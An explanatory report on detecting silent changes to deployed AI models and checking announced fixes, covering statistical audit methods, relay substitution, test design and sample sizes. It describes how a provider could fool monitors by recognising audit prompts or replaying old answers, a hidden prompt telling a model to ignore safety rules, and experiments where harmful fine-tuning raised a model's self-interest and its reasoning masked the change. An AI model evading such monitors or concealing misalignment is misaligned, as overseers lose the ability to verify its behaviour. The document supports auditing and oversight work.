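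One user, Stella Laurenzo, analyzed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first toward editing code straight away. Saved records are useful because they provide a baseline from before anyone knew one would be needed. They are weaker evidence than repeated prompts, because the user's tasks may also have changed. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but the faults Anthropic acknowledged closely match the symptoms Laurenzo described.

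A change in reasoning effort could affect safety as well as quality. Kaplan trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behavior was not visibly different whether three-quarters of the training advice was harmful or none was. With reasoning switched off, its behavior got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan created this problem deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that commercial models have it, but it is a reason for testers to record the reasoning setting and, where they can, to test with reasoning both on and off.

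### Asking America.gov the same question twice

On 29 September 2026 the US government launched a chatbot on America.gov that runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. CNN's Daniel Dale asked it about claims by President Trump, and it contradicted many of them, citing federal data. It answered, for example, that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election and that Trump had not inherited the worst inflation in history. When Dale checked the next day, the chatbot declined to answer either question and did the same on many other topics, according to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026). The White House said only that it would keep updating the site.

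Dale's check took almost no effort and found a difference that no release note had announced. Other newsrooms' results make it harder to say what had changed. Weissert (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* that refusals had begun on the first day, while Trump was still speaking at the launch. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported that the chatbot still contradicted the inflation claim when Agence France-Presse asked on the second day.

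*Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) describes the most thorough comparison. At about 9:15 on the second morning, the chatbot refused to tell Lotz who had won the election, but that day it told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. The wording of the question sometimes mattered. By the time Lotz's article appeared that afternoon, the chatbot was again giving Lotz answers like those at launch. Someone who had asked only at launch and that afternoon would have concluded that nothing had changed.

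David Nesting, a former federal technology official, suggested several innocent explanations to Lotz. Questions on the edge of what the system treats as political might get different responses by chance, and Gemini and Grok might handle them differently. The site can also reuse stored answers for up to two hours, so asking again too soon may return an answer from before a change. Even so, several newsrooms got similarly worded refusals on a range of topics within a day of launch, which makes a new instruction or filter more likely than chance alone. The evidence can't show who made such a change or why.

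### What each way of tracking costs and misses

The studies and news reports use several designs, and an auditor's choice depends partly on whether the change has already happened.

| Design | Cost | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off repeat, such as Dale's | Minutes to a few days | That answers differed between two dates | The date of the change, brief reversals and, without repeated questions, chance |
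| Comparison of named versions, such as Fan and colleagues' | Moderate; about 36,000 graded answers in their case | Which version does better on identical questions | Changes made under the same name, and retired versions |
| Scheduled panel, such as ChatLog | Low fees but months of upkeep | When a change happened and whether it lasted | Rare faults, and behavior outside the chosen questions |
| Continuous monitoring, such as hourly checks of an API | Many small requests and constant upkeep | Changes that last only hours | Usually, whether the behavior became better or worse |
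| Analysis of saved conversations, such as Laurenzo's | No new requests, but a lot of analysis | Changes in real use, including unexpected ones | Whether the model changed or the user's tasks did |

Fees need not be the main obstacle to running a panel. Tu and colleagues paid $0.002 per thousand tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), so their 3,000 short answers a day would have cost roughly a dollar or two. Current models that reason at length can cost much more per answer, and grading adds to the cost. Panels that test an app are also slower. At the pace Wang and colleagues set for their software, they would have needed two and a half days to ask as many questions as Tu and colleagues asked in one.

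The baseline is harder to get than the money, because nobody can collect it after the company has replaced the old version. An outside group that wants to check future fixes could ask the app the same few hundred questions every week, covering the behaviors companies are most likely to need to correct, and save every answer. When the answers shift or a company announces a fix, the group can immediately run a larger test that includes the original questions and compare the answers to those questions with the ones from the preceding weeks.

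## How can a silent change be detected from a model's answers?

A group that saves an app's answers every week has to decide when a difference between two weeks' answers is more than chance. At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. An unchanged model can therefore give different answers to the same question, and even a word-for-word repeat doesn't rule out a change. Statisticians treat this as a two-sample problem. They ask how often two sets of answers would differ this much if both came from the same probabilities.

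The methods below test for any change in those probabilities, good or bad. They can use trivial prompts and don't require grading the answers, so they cost far less than a test of behavior and can run daily or even hourly.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the two-sample problem into a practical audit. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a reference, which can be a trusted copy of the model or, for detecting a silent update, the same API at an earlier date. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected about ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long.

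The test measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates a distance between the two sets, known as the maximum mean discrepancy:

distance = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose two old answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two new answers also match at 12, but an old and a new answer match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the model hadn't changed, all three averages would be about 12 and the distance would be close to zero.

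The auditor runs a permutation test to find out how large a distance chance alone can produce. The auditor pools the old and new answers, splits them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and recalculates the distance, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If the model is unchanged, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, so the real distance should be similar to the shuffled ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01, and the auditor has good reason to think something changed.

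In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as storing the weights at lower precision or adding a hidden watermark to the text. It also detected retraining on a subject unrelated to the prompts. After Gao and colleagues trained a small Llama model on computer code for only 42 steps, the test detected the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia text more than half the time. An auditor could therefore detect that a company has retrained a model to flatter less without using prompts about flattery.

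A study in summer 2024 applied the test to 31 endpoints running four of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint is one model as served by one company. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could use their own copies as the reference. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's originals, and each audit cost less than $1. The outputs of Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original's about as much as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

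The test does worse when the change is small or affects only some answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues tried it on models compressed to 8-bit precision in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). For the smaller models, it detected the compression less than 20% of the time. For a larger model, it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version. A company that first installs an update on a fifth of its servers would produce the same kind of mixture, so an audit early in a rollout could easily miss the change.

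### Checking answers against a local copy

An auditor who has the model's weights can learn more from each answer. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 ordinary user prompts once to the API and 100 times to a local copy of the model. They score each answer by how far down each of its tokens ranks in the local model's list of likely next tokens. For each prompt, they then calculate the fraction of the 100 local scores that the API's score exceeds, so a score higher than 73 of them has a rank of 0.73.

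If the API runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so the 100 ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it runs a version that picks unlikely words more often, the ranks cluster near 1. The standard Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the ranks depart from an even spread.

Zhu and colleagues compared their rank test with Gao and colleagues' older test, varying the share of altered answers from none to all. Averaged over those shares, the rank test detected a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma model 39% of the time and the older test 21%. When the provider had added a hidden system prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules, the rank test detected the change 86 to 90% of the time and the older test 75 to 82%. Neither test could reliably detect the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral.

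The rank test is also less easily misled by formatting. One host's API left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. The older test flagged that endpoint every time. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, it flagged the endpoint 21% of the time.

The rank test requires a local copy of the model, so it can't be used on ChatGPT or Claude, whose weights OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish. It can show whether a host serves the corrected version of an open model, which matters when a developer has released a fix for a model that dozens of companies run.

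### Tracking log probabilities

Some APIs report log probabilities along with the text. These are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens, including those not chosen for the reply. A one-word reply can therefore come with 5 to 20 precise numbers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap test that sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records these numbers.

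A token's log probability varies slightly between requests even when the model is unchanged, because servers process requests in batches of different sizes and on different machines. The test therefore averages each token's log probability over several requests before a given time and several after it, then takes the absolute difference between the two averages. The test statistic is the mean of these differences over all the tokens. For example, if one token's average goes from −0.50 to −0.55 and another's from −1.20 to −1.00, the differences are 0.05 and 0.20, and the statistic is 0.125. A permutation test then shows whether the usual variation between requests could explain the result.

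To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models, many barely different from the originals. The accuracy in the table is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The costs are estimates for hourly sampling at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
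| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Repeating 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Chauvin and colleagues designed both the winning method and the benchmark, which could have biased the comparison, but probably not enough to explain a thousandfold difference in cost. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary retraining. All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a common technique that trains a small add-on and changes the model much less. If a company used LoRA for a narrow behavioral fix, a monitor might miss it.

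They also watched 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's numbers with the previous day's and reported a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above what was normal for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models. Part of that imbalance is because companies that mainly host open models ran about four-fifths of the endpoints. Even so, a model with public weights may not stay the same when a host runs it.

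The changes are "suspected" because no provider confirmed one. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some of the earlier cases, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The monitor found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including gpt-4o-2024-08-06, a dated snapshot it tracked from June to December 2025. This is useful to anyone who plans to compare an old version with a new one, because the comparison assumes that the old version has stayed the same. Until now, the evidence for that assumption was mostly the provider's promise.

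The main obstacle is limited API access. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities. According to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI's API offered log probabilities in March 2025, but Anthropic's did not. Access can also get worse without notice. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests made through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 models, although its own API still accepted such requests.

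### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, achieved similar sensitivity from text alone. Their method, B3IT, uses prompts where the model's two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied, so a very small change to the model can alter which one it outputs.

The effect depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly tokens are chosen. A model gives each possible token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. If there are two candidates and their scores differ by d, the higher-scoring one has probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)) at temperature T. The table shows a token's probability before and after an update raises its score by 0.01, first for a prompt where the two tokens were tied and then for an ordinary prompt where it was already ahead by 2.

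| Temperature | Tied prompt | Ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, then 50.2% | 88.1%, then 88.2% |
| 0.01 | 50%, then 73.1% | 100%, then 100% |
| 0.001 | 50%, then 99.995% | 100%, then 100% |

At temperature 1, an auditor would need roughly 600,000 answers from each version to detect the change reliably with the tied prompt. Near temperature zero, a few answers are enough, because the model used to give both tokens and now gives only one. The ordinary prompt can't reveal the change at low temperature because it produces the same token before and after.

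Exact ties should almost never happen, but Chauvin and colleagues found many, which they attribute to rounding in the computer's arithmetic and to the small variations between requests that also affect log probabilities. An auditor can find ties without knowing the model's internals by sending many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping any that produce more than one answer. The search succeeded on about three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints, and on most it took fewer than 1,500 requests. The auditor has to repeat it for each model, because a prompt that produces a tie on one model is no more likely than any other prompt to produce a tie on a different model.

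After the search, the auditor asks each tied prompt 50 times to establish a baseline, and then three times at every check. One prompt is not enough, because even if the model hasn't changed and gives each of two tokens half the time, its three answers will all match one time in four. With five such prompts, this will happen on all of them in only about one check in a thousand. Chauvin and colleagues tried several combinations and chose five prompts with three answers each to balance accuracy and cost.

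B3IT reached an accuracy of 0.90 on a larger set of altered models than the earlier study used, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best earlier text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost. In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, with one check a day, B3IT found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company began sending requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model. Two other changes, on DeepSeek endpoints at other hosts, may reflect a similar replacement.

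To use B3IT, a tester must be able to set the temperature and see the first token the model writes, and newer models often allow neither. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. Many current models also reason before they answer, and if the provider hides the reasoning, the tester can't see the first token. B3IT failed for that reason on two OpenAI open-weight models that Amazon hosts. Chauvin and colleagues also left expensive endpoints out of their survey of 131, so their success rate may not apply to the leading models.

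### Auditing companies that resell access

A relay is a service that passes a customer's prompts to other companies' models, often for less than the official price. A dishonest relay can save money by substituting a cheaper model. An auditor can compare the relay's answers with the official API's on the same day, without needing a record of earlier answers.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test built on five prompts that ask the model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colors. Models pick some options more often than others, and these options differ between models. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) had already used this tendency to identify models by asking for a random number between 1 and 100.

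Miao and colleagues collect 1,000 reusable official answers to each prompt and 50 from the relay. For each prompt, they calculate how many times each option should appear if both sources had the same preferences. They square the difference between each actual and expected count, divide it by the expected count, and add the results to get the chi-squared statistic. Suppose the official model picks 7 in 600 of 1,000 answers and the relay picks it in 15 of 50. The statistic is about 17.7, and if both sources had the same preferences, a value at least that large would occur about three times in 100,000. A final formula combines the results from the five prompts and gives heavy weight to one very unusual result, even if the other four look normal.

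Miao and colleagues tried the test on every pairing of 16 current models. For the four they examined most closely, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, it was correct more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

The test also reacts to harmless differences in settings. When Miao and colleagues kept the correct model but added a neutral system prompt or slightly changed the temperature, some models often failed. DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99% of audits when the researchers asked for lowercase answers or made similar changes. This is a serious weakness in a test meant to expose fraud. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to overcome it by looking for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write under any legitimate settings. The same sensitivity can help someone watching for silent updates, because companies often fix behavior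 by editing the system prompt.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, using factual questions that cheaper models tend to get wrong. Nine relays gave answers that differed from the official API's for at least one model, and seven of those nine were among the ten cheapest. When Wu and colleagues repeated 35 of the comparisons 11 to 18 days later, seven had a different result. They didn't compare the official API with itself over the same interval, so nobody knows how many of these seven differences reflect real changes at the relay. In simulations where a relay replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with those of the cheaper, closely related GPT-6 Luna, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time.

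Researchers who check a fix through a relay should first compare the relay's answers with the official API's. Otherwise they might be unable to tell a failed fix from a substituted model.

### What the methods need

| Method | Access it needs | Requests per check | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text, and earlier answers or a reference copy | About 250 | Under $1 per audit |
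| Rank-based uniformity test | Text, and a local copy of the weights | 100, plus 10,000 answers from the local copy | API fees and a graphics processor |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | One per hour | $0.14 a year |
| B3IT | Text, control of temperature and a visible first token | 15, after a search for tied prompts | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
| Five-prompt relay test | Text, and answers from the official API | 250, plus 5,000 for the reference | Up to $0.05 per audit and $0.96 for the reference |

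Consumer apps offer none of the special access in the table, such as log probabilities or temperature control, so only the text-only methods can be used. At the pace Wang and colleagues used for their app tests, collecting 250 answers would take about five hours, which is slow but manageable once a week. Testers would have to compare the app with itself at an earlier date, using the same account and settings with memory off, because the app's own instructions would make its answers differ from the API's even if the model were the same. Nobody has yet shown how often such a test would raise false alarms in an app.

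### From a detected change to a verified fix

A detector can show when a system changed without showing what changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the answers with a baseline. In December 2025 it detected a change at Parasail, a company that hosts models. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model to another hardware provider, so the monitor had detected a real change even though nobody had altered the model.

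The timing of a detected change can help narrow down its cause. Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an average endpoint has about a one-in-sixty chance of an unrelated change in any given week. If a company announces a retrained model on a Tuesday and the monitor registers a change that day, coincidence is unlikely. The same match would be weak evidence on an unstable endpoint. Leshin and colleagues found that one host's version of the Kimi K2 model triggered an alert at nearly every check in November 2025, while the version run by its developer, Moonshot, triggered none.

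Detecting a change around the time a fix was announced doesn't show that the fix works. Companies often put several changes into one release, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and a detector responds to all of them. It also doesn't show whether flattery increased or decreased. To measure that, the auditor needs graded answers to relevant prompts and a test large enough to detect the difference.

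Methods that identify which version replaced the old one need examples of the candidates. In simulations, Miao and colleagues could identify a substitute almost perfectly from ten answers per prompt, as long as it was one of the models they had already sampled. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a similar library of candidates and also estimates, before an audit starts, how many requests it will need. A newly corrected model won't be in anyone's library. An auditor can add it only if the company offers it under its own name, and in that case there is less need to identify it from its answers.

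The meaning of a negative result depends on what the company said it changed. If it claims to have retrained a model and a sensitive monitor detects no difference, the claim is in doubt, at least for that access surface. The monitor could still miss a very light retraining. If the company says it added a safety classifier or a router, a negative result is almost no evidence either way. The letter "x" doesn't look like a message from someone in crisis, so it would never trigger the classifier, and the router would send it to the usual model. The auditor would have to use prompts that should trigger the new component. Model Equality Testing allows this because it works with any set of prompts.

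Monitoring an API also misses changes made only in an app. Chauvin and colleagues note that users of Grok on X got a version with an altered system prompt three times in 2025. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these changes and a bad update for the other. Someone tracking Grok through the API would probably have missed all three.

A provider that knows how a test works can also try to defeat it by recognizing the monitor's prompts and sending them to the old model, or by storing the old model's answers and repeating them. Natural prompts, like those Zhu and colleagues use, are harder to recognize than an "x" sent every hour, and auditors can keep their tied prompts secret. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test was reliable against a determined provider. They recommend attestation, in which secure hardware produces a cryptographic statement of which model is running.

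A company that has announced a fix, unlike one that updates its model silently, wants outsiders to see a change. Almost any retraining would produce one, whether or not it improved the model's behavior.

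## How should a before-and-after test be designed, and how large must it be?

A before-and-after test needs answers from the old version, and enough answers from both versions to distinguish an improvement from chance. Outside testers have often had too few answers, or none from the old version. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o and Reuters' two rounds of testing on Grok each produced a difference that could be due to chance.

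### Saving the old answers

OpenAI published the results of its October 2025 update for users in distress 24 days after deploying it, so anyone who decided to check them then was late to start collecting answers from the old version. CCDH happened to have a baseline from testing GPT-5 in August. When OpenAI objected that the test predated its update, CCDH could have sent the same prompts again and compared the answers, provided the model it had tested also received the update.

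Testers should archive complete answers, not just scores. A score can change when the test changes, as happened with OpenAI's test for emotional reliance, but a tester who keeps the answers can regrade those from both versions of the model with a new method.

Choosing prompts because the old version failed on them exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI's tests for users in distress also had this problem. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 prompts badly 30% of the time. If a tester keeps only the 300 or so prompts that produced a bad answer and runs them again, the failure rate will fall from 100% to about 30% even if the model hasn't changed. The tester can avoid this by rerunning the selected prompts on the old version and using that run as the baseline.

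### A protocol

1. State the claim precisely, including the behavior, the access surface, the subscription plan and the smallest improvement that would matter.
2. Write prompts like those real users send, and add harmless ones that look similar. Divide the prompts at random into two sets, and hold one back until the new version arrives. The company could have found the first set in its logs and trained on it, so a much better result on that set than on the held-out prompts would be suspicious.
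3. Pre-register the test by publishing the grading rules, the number of prompts and the planned calculation before the new version arrives. A published hash of the prompt file lets readers confirm later that the prompts stayed the same, without revealing them.
4. Run the first set on the old version in two separate batches. Comparing these is a null test. Any difference between them is noise, because the system was the same.
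5. Save the date, time, model name, account type, location, temperature, reasoning setting and any system prompt with each answer.
6. Once the company has finished the rollout, repeat the first set with the same accounts and settings, and run the held-out set. If both versions are available, alternate between them during the same hours.
7. Run the first set at both dates on a model that hasn't changed, such as a dated snapshot. Test both versions on a behavior the fix did not target.
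8. Remove the dates and version names, shuffle the old and new answers together, and give them to graders who don't know which is which.
9. Publish the result for every prompt, not only the totals.

The comparisons in step 7 help separate the fix's effect from other changes. If the unchanged model's score also improves, the grading has probably shifted. If the new version improves just as much on behavior the fix didn't target, the company may have made the model more cautious in general.

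Graders may still guess the version from an answer's style. If a new version writes much shorter answers, as ChatGPT's teen mode did, shuffling them won't hide the difference.

### Why the same prompt can get different answers

Testers often set the temperature to zero to get identical answers, since the software then picks the most likely token every time, but the answers may still differ. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0, which produce two different sums in a common 16-bit format, depending on the order.

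Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the calculations. Batch size varies with how many other people are using the service, which a tester can't control. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Thinking Machines Lab identified this varying load as the main reason that nearly all language-model services give inconsistent answers.

Such tiny differences matter most when two tokens are nearly tied, as in the prompts that B3IT uses. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. Across the 12, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage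 points on a set of competition mathematics problems, but only about 1 point on a larger set of 500 problems. Calculating in 32-bit precision removed nearly all the variation, but API customers usually can't choose the precision.

Some APIs accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws used to pick tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed does not control small numerical differences in the probabilities themselves. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of fixed-seed answers from OpenAI's API still diverged at a small number of positions. Some software gives the same result at any batch size, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that some serving systems have begun to adopt it.

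The variation affects safety tests too. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one verdict (refused, partly answered or answered) across the 20 runs. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% changed verdict between seeds, although some of those changes came from the AI grader's inconsistency. Verdicts were most stable for the 15 requests about self-harm and least stable for requests for copyrighted text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation has a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and almost none on those near 0 or 1. Noise is therefore likely to be greatest on borderline requests.

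Temperature zero is also a poor choice for checking a fix, because most users don't get temperature-zero answers. If a model gives a dangerous answer one time in five at its normal setting, its temperature-zero answer may be safe both before and after the fix, and the test would then miss the improvement. Running each prompt several times at the product's normal settings is better. For one model in Larsen's study, a single run at temperature 1 matched the majority verdict 90% of the time, and three runs matched it about 95% of the time.

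### What 120 prompts can show

CCDH judged 63 of GPT-5's 120 answers harmful, or 52.5%, and 52 of GPT-4o's, or 43.3%. The difference is 9.2 percentage points. If the two sets of answers were independent, the standard error, which measures how much chance typically moves such a difference, would be:

√(0.525 × 0.475 / 120 + 0.433 × 0.567 / 120) = 0.064, or 6.4 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from about −3 to 22 points. The totals are consistent with GPT-5 being anywhere from slightly better than GPT-4o to much worse.

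The answers weren't independent, though, because both models got the same prompts. Only prompts that one model failed and the other passed help show which model is worse, and the totals Futurism reported don't show how many of those there were. The table gives three possibilities, all consistent with the totals of 63 and 52.

| Only GPT-5 harmful | Only GPT-4o harmful | 95% interval for the difference |
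|---|---|---|
| 11 prompts | 0 prompts | 4 to 14 points |
| 15 prompts | 4 prompts | 2 to 16 points |
| 36 prompts | 25 prompts | −3 to 22 points |

In the first two cases, CCDH would have had good evidence that GPT-5 was worse on prompts of this kind. The last case is roughly what would happen if the two models failed on unrelated prompts, so that pairing added nothing. CCDH's evidence could be fairly strong or quite weak, and we can't tell which without the prompt-by-prompt results.

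A test of this size is more than enough to detect a large difference. The two models differed by 90 points in how often they encouraged the user to continue, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

Repeating each prompt makes a paired comparison more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes the noise caused by a model's varying answers to the same question from the noise caused by the choice of questions. On a programming test with 164 questions, two typical models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be statistically significant. Pairing the questions reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging several answers per question reduces it to between 2 and 4. Averaging can't remove the noise from the choice of questions, so running ten prompts a hundred times each shows little about how a model responds to other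 prompts.

### Reuters' two rounds with Grok

Grok produced sexualized images in 45 of 55 attempts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, a fall of 14.4 percentage points. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 32 points to a rise of 3, so these results are consistent with no change.

Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the attempts weren't independent. Nine reporters ran them, and at least one followed a successful request with more extreme versions in the same conversation, according to the Irish Examiner. Once Grok has complied, it may be more likely to comply again. If this clustering of related attempts doubled the variance, the 98 attempts would provide only as much information as 49 independent ones, and the interval would run from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 10.

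The second round also came five days after Reuters first asked X and xAI for comment. By then the companies knew about the investigation, so a real improvement could have been a response to it rather than part of the announced curbs. Someone planning two rounds should finish both before asking for comment.

None of this weakens Reuters' main finding that Grok still made these images after the announcement, for which the reporters had 74 examples.

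### How many prompts a fix needs

A test's power is its chance of detecting an improvement that is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the failure rate is p₁ before the fix and p₂ after it, the number of independent prompts needed for each version is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction for two of its three categories. For a behavior that occurred in 10% of answers before the fix, p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.035, and the formula gives 230. The table also shows the sample size needed to detect a smaller reduction.

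| Failure rate before the fix | Prompts per version to detect a 65% reduction | Prompts per version to detect a 30% reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 170 |
| 10% | 230 | 1,350 |
| 1% | 2,500 | 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 25,000 | 150,000 |

When failures are rare, the number of prompts needed rises about tenfold each time the failure rate falls tenfold. The software described earlier for testing chatbot apps can run 230 prompts in an afternoon, but needs three weeks to run 25,000. An outside group can therefore realistically check a large fix to a common failure in an app, but not a modest fix to a rare one.

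Random samples of real conversations would need to be far larger. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, so collecting 230 such messages would require searching about 460,000 for each version. A test that uses difficult prompts can be much smaller. On OpenAI's own hard test for psychosis and mania, the failure rate fell from about 73% to 7%, a change that a dozen prompts per version would probably detect.

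The formula also gives the smallest difference an existing test could reliably detect, about 2.8 standard errors. That is 18 points for CCDH's test, treated as unpaired, and 25 points for Reuters' two rounds. If either test had found no difference, a sizable one could still have existed.

After a successful fix, a tester may see no failures at all. The "rule of three" estimates how high the failure rate could still be. If the true rate is p, the chance of n answers in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 100 clean answers, the failure rate could still be 3%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean answers. The rule is too rough for very small samples, but (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 can easily be solved exactly. For example, the chatbot Ash offered crisis resources in each of six conversations about suicide or self-harm, a result compatible with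 a failure rate as high as 39%.

### Kaplan's calibrated test

Kaplan tried several of these precautions together on models that had changed by a known amount. The main tests had 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether a model would take more resources than its task required, and 30 about accepting human oversight. Each question appeared in six paraphrases, for 180 prompts per subject. Another 35 prompts were plainly harmful requests. A separate AI model classified the replies, and Kaplan measured the change in the percentage that were acceptable, or "aligned."

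#### Noise and sensitivity

Kaplan ran the null test on 40 models and configurations, asking each one every question twice. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. Without a null test, a tester could easily mistake a 3-point change for a real one.

Paraphrases of a question tend to get similar answers, so Kaplan treated the six versions of each question as one cluster. Treating the prompts as independent would have understated the variance of a comparison by up to a factor of three. In the worst case, 180 prompts provided only as much information as 60 independent ones.

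To find out what the test could detect, Kaplan induced different amounts of bad behavior in the open model Qwen3.5-9B by training it further on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The baseline was the model trained only on correct advice, because extra training can change behavior even when its content is harmless. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on correct advice.

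When a comparison showed no significant change, Kaplan reported how large a change the data could not rule out. With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful advice scored 1.2 points lower on self-interest than the baseline, and the data ruled out a change of more than about 3 points in either direction. With reasoning off, the model trained on 25% harmful advice scored 4.7 points lower. That wasn't statistically significant, but the fall could have been as large as 9 points. Reporting both results as "no significant change" would have hidden that the second left room for a much larger change.

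#### Reasoning on and off

The effects of the harmful training were much easier to see with reasoning off. The table shows the percentage-point change in acceptable answers about self-interest, compared with the model trained only on correct advice.

| Share of harmful training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
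| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

Readings from inside the model also moved steadily with the share of harmful training, so the change was present even when the answers didn't show it. In a separate experiment with the 75% model, at most 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, shrinking the fall from 21 points to 5. Fewer than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an acceptable answer, so the model rarely reached a bad conclusion in its reasoning and then covered it up.

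Kaplan suggests that reasoning may let the original safety training take effect again, or that training on direct answers mainly affects direct answers. In either case, a test with reasoning on doesn't show how a product will behave if it turns reasoning off or shortens it to save money. It is also unsafe to assume that results with reasoning off will hold with it on, since OpenAI's updated GPT-5 Instant scored far higher on mental health than the slower GPT-5 Thinking.

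#### Limits

Kaplan studied two small open models and made them worse, whereas a fix is supposed to make a model better. With reasoning on, the original Qwen already gave acceptable answers about self-interest 96% of the time, so the test could have detected a decline but had almost no room to show an improvement. To check a fix, testers need prompts on which the old version fails fairly often.

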